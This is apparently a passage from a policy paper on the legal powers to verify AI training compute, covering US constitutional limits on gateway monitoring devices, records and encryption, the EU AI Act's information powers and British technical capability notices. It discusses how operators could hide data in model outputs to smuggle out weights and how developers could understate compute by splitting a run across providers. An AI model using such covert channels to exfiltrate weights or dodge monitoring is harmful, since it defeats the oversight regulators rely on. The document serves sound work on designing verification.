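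Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It* would also require each country to create or empower an agency that could punish banned research, and to change its laws where necessary. The ISIA could place permanent auditors in selected high-risk organisations. These would mostly be research organisations rather than operators, but a permanent auditor needs a different kind of legal authority from an inspector with a warrant for one visit.

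### The gateway device

Occasional inspections would miss most training runs while they were in progress. If a regulator visited 20 of the country's 50 largest sites each year, in random order and at even intervals, its chance of reaching either provider's site during the 100-day split run would be only about one in five. Inspectors who arrived in time could count the accelerators and read the power meters, but they couldn't tell by looking what the machines were computing. Equipment that stays on the site could monitor runs between visits and identify what the machines were computing.

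*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a design for the traffic-fingerprinting device mentioned earlier, which it calls a gateway device. The device would normally sit just inside the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic and would work as follows.

1. The device overwrites the spare fields in each packet of data and sends the packets out on a fixed schedule, so that nobody can hide a message in the fields or the timing. Where it needs random numbers, the operator and the verifier generate them together, and neither can control the result.
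2. It calculates a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
3. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can therefore check that no customer data is leaking out.
4. The operator stores the original data. The verifier later picks some hashes, and the operator sends the matching data to a separate secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

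The verifier can check a random sample of the records instead of all of them. If 0.1% of the records are false, a sample of 3,200 will include at least one false record 96% of the time.

The design is based on existing parts but still needs testing, and it works only if the site has no other connection to the outside world. Its designers focused on data centres that answer users' requests rather than those that train models. They estimate that a dishonest operator running 200,000 accelerators at full capacity could hide about 40 megabits per second in a model's answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per accelerator, a site with 16,000 would need about a month. The device would make it much harder, but not impossible, to move the results of a secret training run.

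These weaknesses matter legally because a court is more likely to accept a burden if it produces good evidence. All the site's traffic would pass through the device, so a fault could take every customer offline. That is a much greater risk than the wearable monitors posed in *Plum Creek*. An ordinary administrative warrant would not be enough, because it permits only an inspection of limited length. Congress would need to authorise the device expressly and decide who pays when it breaks.

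Baker and colleagues discuss sensors that could be fitted to existing sites to measure power use or other physical signals from the chips. The sensors don't read anyone's data and couldn't interrupt the network. But the method requires a separate trusted cluster to analyse the results, and tamper-proof enclosures for the servers would put more of the verifier's equipment inside the operator's building.

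### When equipment takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV* (1982) concerned a New York law that made landlords let cable television companies install equipment on their buildings. Jean Loretto's apartment building had a thin cable and some small metal boxes on the roof. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a permanent physical occupation authorised by the government is always a taking, even if it is small and serves the public. The state had set the usual payment at one dollar, and the Court left the amount for the New York courts to decide.

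A gateway device that belongs to the verifier and stays in the operator's building closely resembles the cable in Loretto. The government could still require it, but would have to pay. Assuming a rack of space rents for $3,000 a month, the government would owe each provider about $10,000 for the 100 days. Operators would worry far more about losing customers who distrust the device, and courts usually don't count lost goodwill as part of just compensation.

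Congress might avoid a taking by making operators buy and own the device. In *Loretto* the Court distinguished the cable from smoke detectors and mailboxes, which the law can require landlords to install and which the landlords own. An operator could tamper with equipment it owns, but the gateway design partly addresses this risk by letting the verifier supply and check the components it relies on. The operator could own a sealed component that the verifier had built, although a court might disregard that ownership if the operator had no real control over the component.

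Temporary access can also be a taking. California had given union organisers a right to enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this was a taking. Chief Justice Roberts set out several exceptions, aware that the ruling might seem to threaten food and safety inspections. An owner cannot claim compensation for an entry that property law has always allowed, such as a reasonable search with a warrant. The government may also make access a condition of a permit or other benefit, if the access is connected to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the risk. Roberts expected this exception to cover most health and safety inspections.

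An annual visit under an administrative warrant should therefore be safe. The permit exception offers the best argument for a longer presence, such as a resident auditor or a gateway device. Congress could require a federal licence for clusters above a certain size and make monitoring a condition of the licence. The connection is clear enough, because the monitoring would address the danger that justified the licence. Proportionality would depend on the size threshold. A court would more easily accept a device on a cluster of 100,000 accelerators than on one of 750, which is far too small for a frontier training run.

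Operators would reply that running computers in one's own building is an ordinary use of property, not a government benefit. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government could not treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit and demand part of the crop in return. The government could cite *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Court let it require companies to submit safety data before selling pesticides. In *Horne*, the Court distinguished that case by explaining that pesticides are dangerous while raisins are not. The result for data centres would probably depend on how well Congress had documented the danger.

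The government could more easily justify requiring a gateway device if it made the device a condition of a benefit that operators have no right to, such as a lease of federal land for a new data centre. Congress ruled out this approach for chemical inspections in the 1998 statute, which forbids the government to make companies waive their constitutional rights in return for a federal contract or benefit. Data-centre operators could ask for the same clause. The statute does allow facility agreements, which can set inspection procedures for a particular site that differ from the general rules. A similar agreement could settle where a gateway device goes, who repairs it and when the operator may disconnect it.

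## What limits do customer privacy, free speech and encryption set?

A regulator with the power to demand records or install a device must still respect the developer's privacy and the operator's freedom of speech. These rights do little to stop the government from collecting figures on how much computing a customer used, but they matter far more if it wants to know what the customer was computing, or wants the operator to judge whether the work was dangerous. Encryption can leave the operator with nothing readable to hand over, and no US statute appears to make a cloud provider build a way around it.

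### The third-party doctrine

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) a search has included any government intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. Under the third-party doctrine, people usually lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

The third-party doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey still obtained a suspect's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had taken the risk that a bank would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police had a telephone company use a pen register to record the numbers dialled by a man they suspected of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. The Court held that he could not expect those numbers to stay private, because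 he gave them to the company when he made each call.

Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to newer records. In *United States v. Edward Soybel* (2021), the Seventh Circuit treated a log of internet addresses like the list of dialled numbers in *Smith*. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Whipple* (2024), police investigating bank robberies used a subpoena to get Walmart's records of a suspect's purchase. The court held that he had voluntarily given the shop that information.

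*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the fullest study of the constitutional questions, concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of how much compute a customer bought, because providers use them for routine business such as billing.

### *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to a week of records showing where a suspect's mobile phone had been. The Court reasoned that the records revealed a great deal about his private life, and that he had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them automatically and people can hardly manage without one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), the police had used a court order under the stored-records law. Prosecutors investigating the split training run would use the same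 kind of order to get utilisation logs, so if a court extended *Carpenter* to those logs, they would need a warrant instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they got a warrant requiring Google to produce location records for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Google found 19 users and gave the police their data without names. The police chose nine to examine more closely, then obtained the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

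On 29 June the Court decided by six votes to three that the police had carried out a search, even though the location records covered only two hours and Chatrie had switched on the feature that created them. Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone. She compared the records to emails and documents that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers. The Court left it to the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

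Lawyers disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine is left. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* argues that the Court has discarded it for sensitive digital services. WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, argues in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) that *Miller* and *Smith* are still good law but cover less and less. Justice Alito warned in his dissent that the majority's reasoning might eventually protect a person's Amazon purchases, though he did not think the decision had formally changed the rule for them.

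The narrower reading fits AI developers better. A figure such as 38.4 million accelerator-hours shows that a company has a large budget, which is less private than the visit to a psychiatrist that two hours of location data can show. A developer also negotiates its cloud contract, whereas a phone user agrees by tapping a prompt on a new phone. In *Morton Salt*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that companies cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. But if a court did decide that some kind of compute record was private, a regulator could not get around the ruling by taking only a small sample, because in *Chatrie* the Court rejected the idea that a search has to exceed some minimum amount of data.

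The doctrine has also supported demands for many customers' records at once. NCLA's *Harper v. O'Donnell Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) describes how the US tax agency obtained three years of transactions by more than 14,000 customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. One of them, James Harper, pointed out that his contract said the records belonged to him. The lower court ruled against him under the third-party doctrine, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2025, a year before *Chatrie*. A list of every cloud customer above 6.9 million accelerator-hours would reveal much less about each customer than Harper's transactions revealed about him.

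### Four kinds of compute data

Detailed logs are the hardest to classify. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), residents challenged new electricity meters that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the readings was a search, because they could show what people were doing indoors. It allowed the programme because the city collected the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone, but warned that it might decide differently if the intervals were shorter or the police had easier access.

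The developer's claim would be weaker because a data centre is not a home. But software can already use similar readings to guess what kind of model a customer is running. A regulator could avoid most of the risk by asking for less detail. It would need only the average utilisation for each of the 100 days to estimate the compute used at one of the two providers. Collecting a reading every minute from each of the 16,000 accelerators over the same period would produce about 2.3 billion readings and reveal much more about the developer's methods.

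Model contents, such as code, training data and weights, have the strongest protection. The Sixth Circuit held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant to get a customer's emails from an internet provider, and *Chatrie*'s comparison with stored documents supports the same rule for files in the cloud. The gateway device described earlier would have to process these contents to make its fingerprints. A federal court in Pennsylvania held in *United States v. Crist* (2008) that fingerprinting the files on a hard drive was a search, so officials would probably need a warrant or the developer's consent to use the device.

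The table gives the likely constitutional minimum for each kind of data. The stored-records law sometimes requires more.

| Kind of data | Closest precedent | Does the government need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Usage totals, such as accelerator types and hours | The Walmart purchase in *Whipple* | Probably not |
| Customer identity, such as names, payment details and IP addresses | *Miller* and *Soybel* | Probably not |
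| Detailed logs of utilisation, memory traffic or power | *Smith* on one side, *Naperville* on the other | Probably not for daily averages, uncertain for frequent readings |
| Model contents | The emails in *Warshak* | Yes, unless the developer consents |

Providers could try to get customers' consent through their terms of service. Lu reports that courts disagree about whether such terms remove a customer's privacy. One federal court held that a Microsoft customer had accepted searches of his files by agreeing to the company's terms. In *Warshak*, by contrast, customers could still expect privacy even though the provider had reserved a right to look at emails. Lu thinks customers do not give up their rights by accepting the current terms of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The government could require providers to add a consent clause, but a developer could argue that its consent was not voluntary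 because every provider's contract would contain the clause.

### When a monitoring operator becomes the government's agent

The Fourth Amendment does not apply to private companies acting for their own reasons. If a cloud provider looks through a customer's files to protect its business and finds evidence of a crime, it can tell the police without violating the Amendment. If it searches on the government's behalf, courts treat it as a government agent and hold it to the same rules as the police.

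Most of the recent law comes from cases about images of child sexual abuse. A federal statute requires online companies to report such images when they know about them, but not to look for them. Many companies look anyway, using software that compares the fingerprints of customers' files with those of known images. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the bank case of the same name, Google's software matched two files attached to an email. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because no law made it scan the email.

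Courts use several tests to decide whether a company's search counts as a government search. According to Lu, some ask whether the government knew about the search and accepted it, and whether the company meant to help the government or itself. The Sixth Circuit asks whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled the search, and whether the two worked together. Under any of these tests, a cloud provider that inspected training data only because a new law required it would have trouble showing that it acted for itself. It could point to its rules against malicious use, but the large providers do not appear to inspect customers' models currently. Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have avoided the problem, because providers would have had to report only training runs they already knew about.

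Whether a provider acts as the government's agent matters only for data the Fourth Amendment protects, which most verification work would not involve. Counting accelerator-hours is probably not a search even when an official does it, so it would not be one when a provider does it under orders.

Even then, a court might allow the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court held that railways were acting for the government when they tested crews' blood and urine after serious accidents, as federal rules required. It still allowed the tests without warrants because their purpose was to make trains safer, not to convict anyone. A compute regulator could argue that checking developers' figures serves a similar purpose. That argument would be much weaker if the regulator routinely passed the results to prosecutors.

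Officials may also need a warrant if they examine more of what a company reports than the company itself did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email, and an analyst at the national clearinghouse for such reports opened the email and looked at all four. The Tenth Circuit held that the clearinghouse was part of the government, or at least its agent, and that the analyst had seen more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal agent opened only the four images that Google's software had matched, but the Ninth Circuit held that the agent had needed a warrant because nobody at Google had looked at the defendant's copies. The Sixth Circuit had allowed the police to do much the same in *Miller*, reasoning that the match was so reliable that the detective learned nothing new by looking.

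If a provider's software flags the developer's job as undeclared training, the flag alone would not entitle officials to open the training data, even under the Sixth Circuit's more lenient rule. This is because software that classifies workloads is much less reliable than a match with a known image, which is almost certain to be right. Officials could, however, include the flag in a warrant application.

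### Reporting a fact and giving an opinion

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, which operators could use to resist some reporting duties. Courts are normally very strict with laws that compel speech, but they are more lenient when a business has to disclose facts about what it sells.

This exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive. He promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might have to pay other costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. As Lu describes the test, a required disclosure must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. Most courts also ask whether the disclosure is reasonably related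 to a substantial government interest, such as national security.

The number of accelerator-hours a customer used is a fact, and the provider already has it for billing. Lu expects that a duty to report such figures would easily pass the test. She is much more doubtful about requiring a provider to decide whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The provider would have to predict what the model could do and decide which uses counted as malicious, often without being able to see the model. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal came close to requiring this.

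The Ninth Circuit decided a comparable case in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on their content rules, including whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and misinformation. A lower court treated this as factual disclosure under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a company could not complete the report without revealing its opinions on controversial subjects. It ordered the lower court to block those parts of the law, and California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

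A cloud provider's case would be somewhat weaker, because moderating political posts is itself a decision about speech, and an engineer's estimate of what a model can do is less contentious than a definition of hate speech. But in another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material, objecting that the state was making companies form and report opinions about risk. A duty to assess a customer's model for danger is open to the same objection.

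The government can avoid most of this by asking for measurements and drawing its own conclusions. For example, it could require providers to report every customer that uses more than 10,000 connected accelerators for over 30 days. The developer in the example would appear in both providers' reports, and neither provider would have to say anything about the developer's model. Asking whether a customer is training a model is harder because, although the answer is a fact, the provider may only be able to guess it. The form should therefore let the provider answer that it does not know.

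### What confidential computing hides

Cloud companies have long encrypted data in storage and on the network. But a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, and at that point an administrator with enough access could copy it. Confidential computing closes this gap in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area and encrypts the memory it uses, with keys that stay inside the chip.
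2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software in the protected area.
3. The customer checks the statement and, if it is satisfied, sends the keys to its data.
4. The chip decrypts the data inside the protected area and encrypts the results before they leave.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer versions of this, according to Lu, and customers can keep control of their own encryption keys. A provider that received a warrant for the developer's training data might be able to hand over only encrypted files. It would still know which machines the developer had rented and for how long, and it could normally still measure their power use, but it might lose some of the more detailed readings. On Nvidia's H100, for example, the confidential mode turns off the chip's performance counters, because someone could use them to work out what the chip was doing.

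Encryption has little effect on measuring how much compute a developer uses, but it makes checking what the workload is much harder. If prosecutors need the contents, they can order the developer to decrypt them. An individual might refuse under the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, but the Supreme Court has long held that companies have no such right. However, the order would alert the developer to the investigation, and the developer might destroy the keys.

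### Is forced decryption compelled speech?

The government could instead try to make the provider build a way into the protected area. No court ruled on Apple's free-speech objection in the San Bernardino case, but Lu applies a version of it to cloud providers:

1. Code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment covers encryption source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
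2. A provider's encryption expresses its position on privacy. Microsoft, for example, tells customers that it does not build backdoors or give governments its encryption keys.
3. An order to build a backdoor would force the provider to contradict that position.
4. A court should therefore uphold the order only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A backdoor into every customer's data would fail, because only a few customers might be training dangerous models, and those few could encrypt their data themselves.

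The strongest reply is that a decryption tool is a working part of a machine, and the government may regulate what machines do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court considered a law that required universities to give military recruiters the same access to students as other employers, even if they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay people. The Court similarly held that the law regulated what the universities did, and that any speech involved, such as emails about the recruiters' visits, was incidental. A cloud provider would likewise remain free to say publicly that it opposed the backdoor.

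The reply seems stronger than the argument, at least for software that only machines will read. If software counted as speech because it reflected a company's values, a carmaker could challenge emissions rules by calling its engine software speech. But *Corley* concerned a ban on distributing code, and no appeals court appears to have decided whether the government can compel a company to write it. Even if the reply is right, a court would ask whether the order burdened more speech than necessary. A tool that revealed only a customer's total compute would pass that test much more easily than one that opened every customer's files.

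### CALEA's exclusions

CALEA, the 1994 wiretap statute, is the closest US precedent for a law that makes companies build surveillance capabilities. Congress passed it because digital telephone networks were making wiretaps harder. It requires telecommunications carriers to be able to isolate a target's communications and send them to investigators without the target noticing. Congress authorised $500 million to help carriers adapt their existing equipment.

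CALEA is nearly useless for compute verification because it excludes information services, which probably include cloud computing, and does not let agencies dictate the design of equipment. Under CALEA, a carrier also has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. So even if a court decided that a cloud provider was a carrier, the provider would not have to decrypt the communications of a developer that kept its own keys.

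The Federal Communications Commission extended CALEA to broadband companies and many internet telephone services in 2005, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year. The company that connects a data centre to the internet may therefore have to be able to intercept the developer's traffic, even if the data-centre operator does not. But most of that traffic is probably encrypted, and it would reveal little about how heavily the accelerators were being used.

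Congress could write a law like CALEA for operators. Ideally, the law would require a narrow capability, such as measuring each large customer's utilisation in a way that still works in confidential mode, and help pay for it. A court can enforce CALEA only if investigators have no reasonable alternative and the carrier can reasonably comply with available technology. A similar rule would protect operators from orders to install receipt-issuing hardware before anyone can supply it. Laws in Britain and Australia already let officials order some companies to build new capabilities.

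### Trade secrets in the government's hands

An operator may also object that its records are trade secrets. Utilisation figures could show rivals how efficient a cluster is and, combined with the accelerator count, help them estimate the size of a developer's next model. The objection does not usually prevent the government from collecting the information, but it can make disclosing it expensive.

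In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and it objected when the agency planned to publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Whether Monsanto had a claim depended on the law in force when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing or using those submitted in that period against the guarantee would be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law in 1978 to allow some disclosure, because it knew the conditions and still chose to apply for permission to sell its products.

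A compute-reporting law should therefore state from the start who may see the figures. If Congress promised operators secrecy and later decided to share their reports with an international verifier, it might have to compensate them. Advance notice may not be enough if operators receive nothing in return. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies report the ingredients of each brand and let the state publish them. The state argued that the companies had accepted the condition by selling cigarettes there, but the court did not think the right to sell a lawful product was enough of a benefit. Operators could likewise argue that being allowed to rent out computers is not enough of a benefit.

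The table applies these limits to the five levels of assistance.

| Level of assistance | Developer's privacy | Is the operator a government agent? | Operator's free speech | Encryption and capability | Trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hand over existing records | Warrant for contents, probably not for totals or identity | Not for records it made for its own business | Low risk for factual records | It can hand over only what it can read | Disclosure after a promise of secrecy may require compensation |
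| 2. Keep new records | Low risk for daily averages, uncertain for frequent readings | Matters only if the Fourth Amendment protects the readings | Low risk for measurements | Confidential mode may hide some readings | The law should say in advance who will see the records |
| 3. Monitor customers | Low risk for ownership checks, warrant for reading code or data | Probably, if the law makes it search | High risk if it must judge whether a model is dangerous | It cannot inspect encrypted work | Workload details may reveal the developer's methods |
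| 4. Admit inspectors or equipment | Warrant or consent | Makes little difference, because officials do the searching | Low risk, because it expresses no opinion | Equipment cannot read data the developer has encrypted | Inspectors may see the layout of the cluster |
| 5. Redesign systems | Depends on what the new hardware reveals | Possibly, if the hardware collects protected data | Disputed for decryption tools, lower risk for hardware that reports totals | CALEA does not require it | Lower risk if the hardware reveals only totals |

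## How do the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia compel technical help?

The EU can make an AI developer disclose how much compute it used to train a model, but its AI Act gives officials no power to demand the same figures from the developer's cloud host. British and Australian ministers can order a cloud provider to build new technical capabilities, something CALEA does not let US officials do. But they can do this only to support policing and intelligence work, so these powers are a poor basis for routine checks on developers not suspected of wrongdoing.

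### What the EU can ask a developer

The AI Act calls the developer of a general-purpose model a "provider", a term that does not include the cloud company that rents it machines. All providers except some that release their models openly must keep technical documentation. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, this documentation covers the computing used in training (for instance in FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

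The energy figure could help check the compute figure, because data centres meter their electricity. But a developer that does not know its energy use may calculate it from the compute figure, as Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Energy and resource efficiency*. The two figures then agree even if the developer has understated both.

The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documentation and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. *Article 91* requires the developer or its representative to "supply the information requested", but gives the Commission no power to request information from anyone else.

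Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

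Suppose the developer in the split training run sells its model in Europe and declares only the 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP it used at the first cloud provider. The declared figure still exceeds the EU threshold, so the developer gains no exemption, but its documentation is false. The Commission could order the developer to produce the invoices from every cloud company it used. If the developer had a turnover of €10 billion and left out the second provider's invoices, it would risk a fine of up to €300 million. The fine is a strong reason to answer honestly, but the Commission would have to discover the omission another way.

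The Commission could ask the second provider to help voluntarily. A willing provider would probably want the developer's permission, because cloud contracts usually promise confidentiality. Some cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Google, also develop models, so Article 91 applies to them. But it covers only the developer of "the model concerned", so the Commission can ask Google about Google's own models but not about a customer's.

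### Evaluations and the machines behind a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to examine the model itself when the answers to an information request are insufficient or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, including source code.

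The European Commission's July rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), set out how far that access can go. They list model weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, and allow officials as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing.

The developer must provide all this, even when somebody else owns the machines. It must also make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation. If its cloud contract bars outsiders from accessing the machines, the developer has to renegotiate or risk a fine. The Commission can therefore put pressure on a cloud provider through its customer, but it cannot penalise the provider for refusing.

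Evaluators would also learn little about training compute from access to the hosting machines. A model often runs on different accelerators from the ones that trained it, and another customer may be using the training cluster by the time of an evaluation. Evaluators with the same access as employees might find the developer's training logs, which would be better evidence than the machines.

### The Commission's first requests

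The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that it would continue to try informal "technical compliance dialogues" first, and use formal powers when dialogue was not enough.

The Commission used these powers within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on them on 26 August. The recipients included more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

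Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. Others went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed to Euractiv that the Commission was using its new powers for the first time (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). No public account of the requests mentions training compute.

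The recipients had to reply, even though the AI Office called each document a "Simple request for information". For some AI products, EU law lets a company ignore a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 contains no such option for models.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that in October the Commission was still reviewing the answers and had not announced any breach. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their recent safety incidents, asking how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's strictest duties rest on what developers say about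 themselves. They urged the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims, including claims about compute.

The Commission already had advice on how to do that. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing methods of measuring a run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel, which a cloud company's engineer might use to report an undeclared run. Monitoring clusters would need operators' cooperation, which the AI Act does not require.

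### EU laws that reach other companies

The EU has already written a broader power into its Digital Services Act of 2022. That law regulates online platforms, with the strictest rules for those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 67, the Commission can request information from these largest platforms and from any other person acting in the course of business who may reasonably be aware of information about a suspected infringement. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, a company that does not answer can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. The Commission can also inspect that company's premises.

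A cloud provider that hosts a platform could easily be such a person. But the Commission must suspect an infringement of the Digital Services Act, which does not regulate training compute. According to the July amendments to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, the Commission may transfer information between the two Acts only if the company agrees. To reach cloud hosts directly, the EU could copy the Digital Services Act's wording on other persons into Article 91 of the AI Act.

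The Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019 was written for physical goods such as toys and machinery. It lets national authorities demand documents, make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. It applies mainly to companies that make, import, distribute or handle a product, and a data-centre landlord does none of those things to an AI model merely by supplying a room.

The July amendments gave the AI Office many of the same powers over certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. These powers cover systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and order a company to retain data. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge checks that the measures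 are not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the inspection is necessary.

Article 75a applies to an "operator", which the Act defines as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. A cloud host is covered only if it has one of these roles in the AI system itself. The power also concerns the finished system, so officials could not rely on it just to check how much computing went into the underlying model.

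One EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, does require data-centre owners and operators to report their energy use and other figures every year if a site has at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power. Each 16-megawatt half of the split run would need a site more than 30 times that threshold. The reports would help a verifier estimate a site's capacity, but the verifier couldn't tell from an annual total what happened during a particular 100 days, and the EU publishes only aggregated data.

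### British technical capability notices

A technical capability notice requires a company to be ready to help with surveillance if asked. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British Secretary of State, normally the Home Secretary, can give one to a postal or telecommunications operator. The notice does not authorise officials to collect anything, so they still need a warrant to intercept messages or interfere with equipment, or a separate authorisation to obtain data about communications.

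The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include most cloud providers. It covers anyone who offers people in the UK a service for creating, managing or storing communications that may travel over a network, and anyone who controls a communication system in the UK. A colocation landlord that runs the building's network could fall within the second part of the definition, but one that supplies only space, power and cooling has a good argument that it does not.

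The notice then goes through several stages.

1. The Secretary of State consults the company and considers the likely benefits, the number of users, technical feasibility, cost and other effects on the company.
2. If the Secretary of State decides that the notice is necessary and proportionate, a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews that decision.
3. The company can refer the notice back for review. A panel of technical experts considers feasibility and cost, while a judicial commissioner considers proportionality.
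4. The Secretary of State can withdraw the notice, or confirm or change it with the approval of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees the system.

Judicial commissioners apply the principles of judicial review, which means they check whether a minister's decision was lawful and reasonable. The Act also requires them to take enough care to protect privacy. Their review gives an operator more protection than a minister's decision alone, but they normally do not hear the operator's arguments before approving the notice.

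A notice can require the company to remove encryption that it, or somebody acting for it, has applied. A notice would be harder to use against a developer that encrypts its own files and keeps the keys. Confidential computing is less clear, because the cloud provider offers the feature but the chip and the customer control the keys. The provider could argue that it did not apply the encryption and could not feasibly remove it anyway.

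The company may not reveal the notice without permission, and the government can seek a court injunction to enforce it. The government must contribute to the cost. Since a 2024 amendment, a company that asks for a review may not make changes in the meantime that would reduce its ability to help. Ministers can separately require companies to warn them before making such changes.

### The Apple notice

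The Home Office gave Apple a technical capability notice in January 2025, which the *Washington Post* revealed the following month. The notice reportedly demanded access to users' encrypted files anywhere in the world. The main obstacle to this access was Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a user's cloud storage with keys Apple does not hold. The demand went much further than the disputed US iPhone orders nine years earlier, which each concerned one phone.

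Apple withdrew the feature from new users in Britain on 21 February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused in April, finding that publishing the bare details would not harm the public interest or national security.

The American government objected too. In August its intelligence director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" that would have exposed Americans' data. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had given Apple a new notice in September, limited to British users. The Home Office would not confirm this. No court appears to have published a ruling on whether either notice was lawful.

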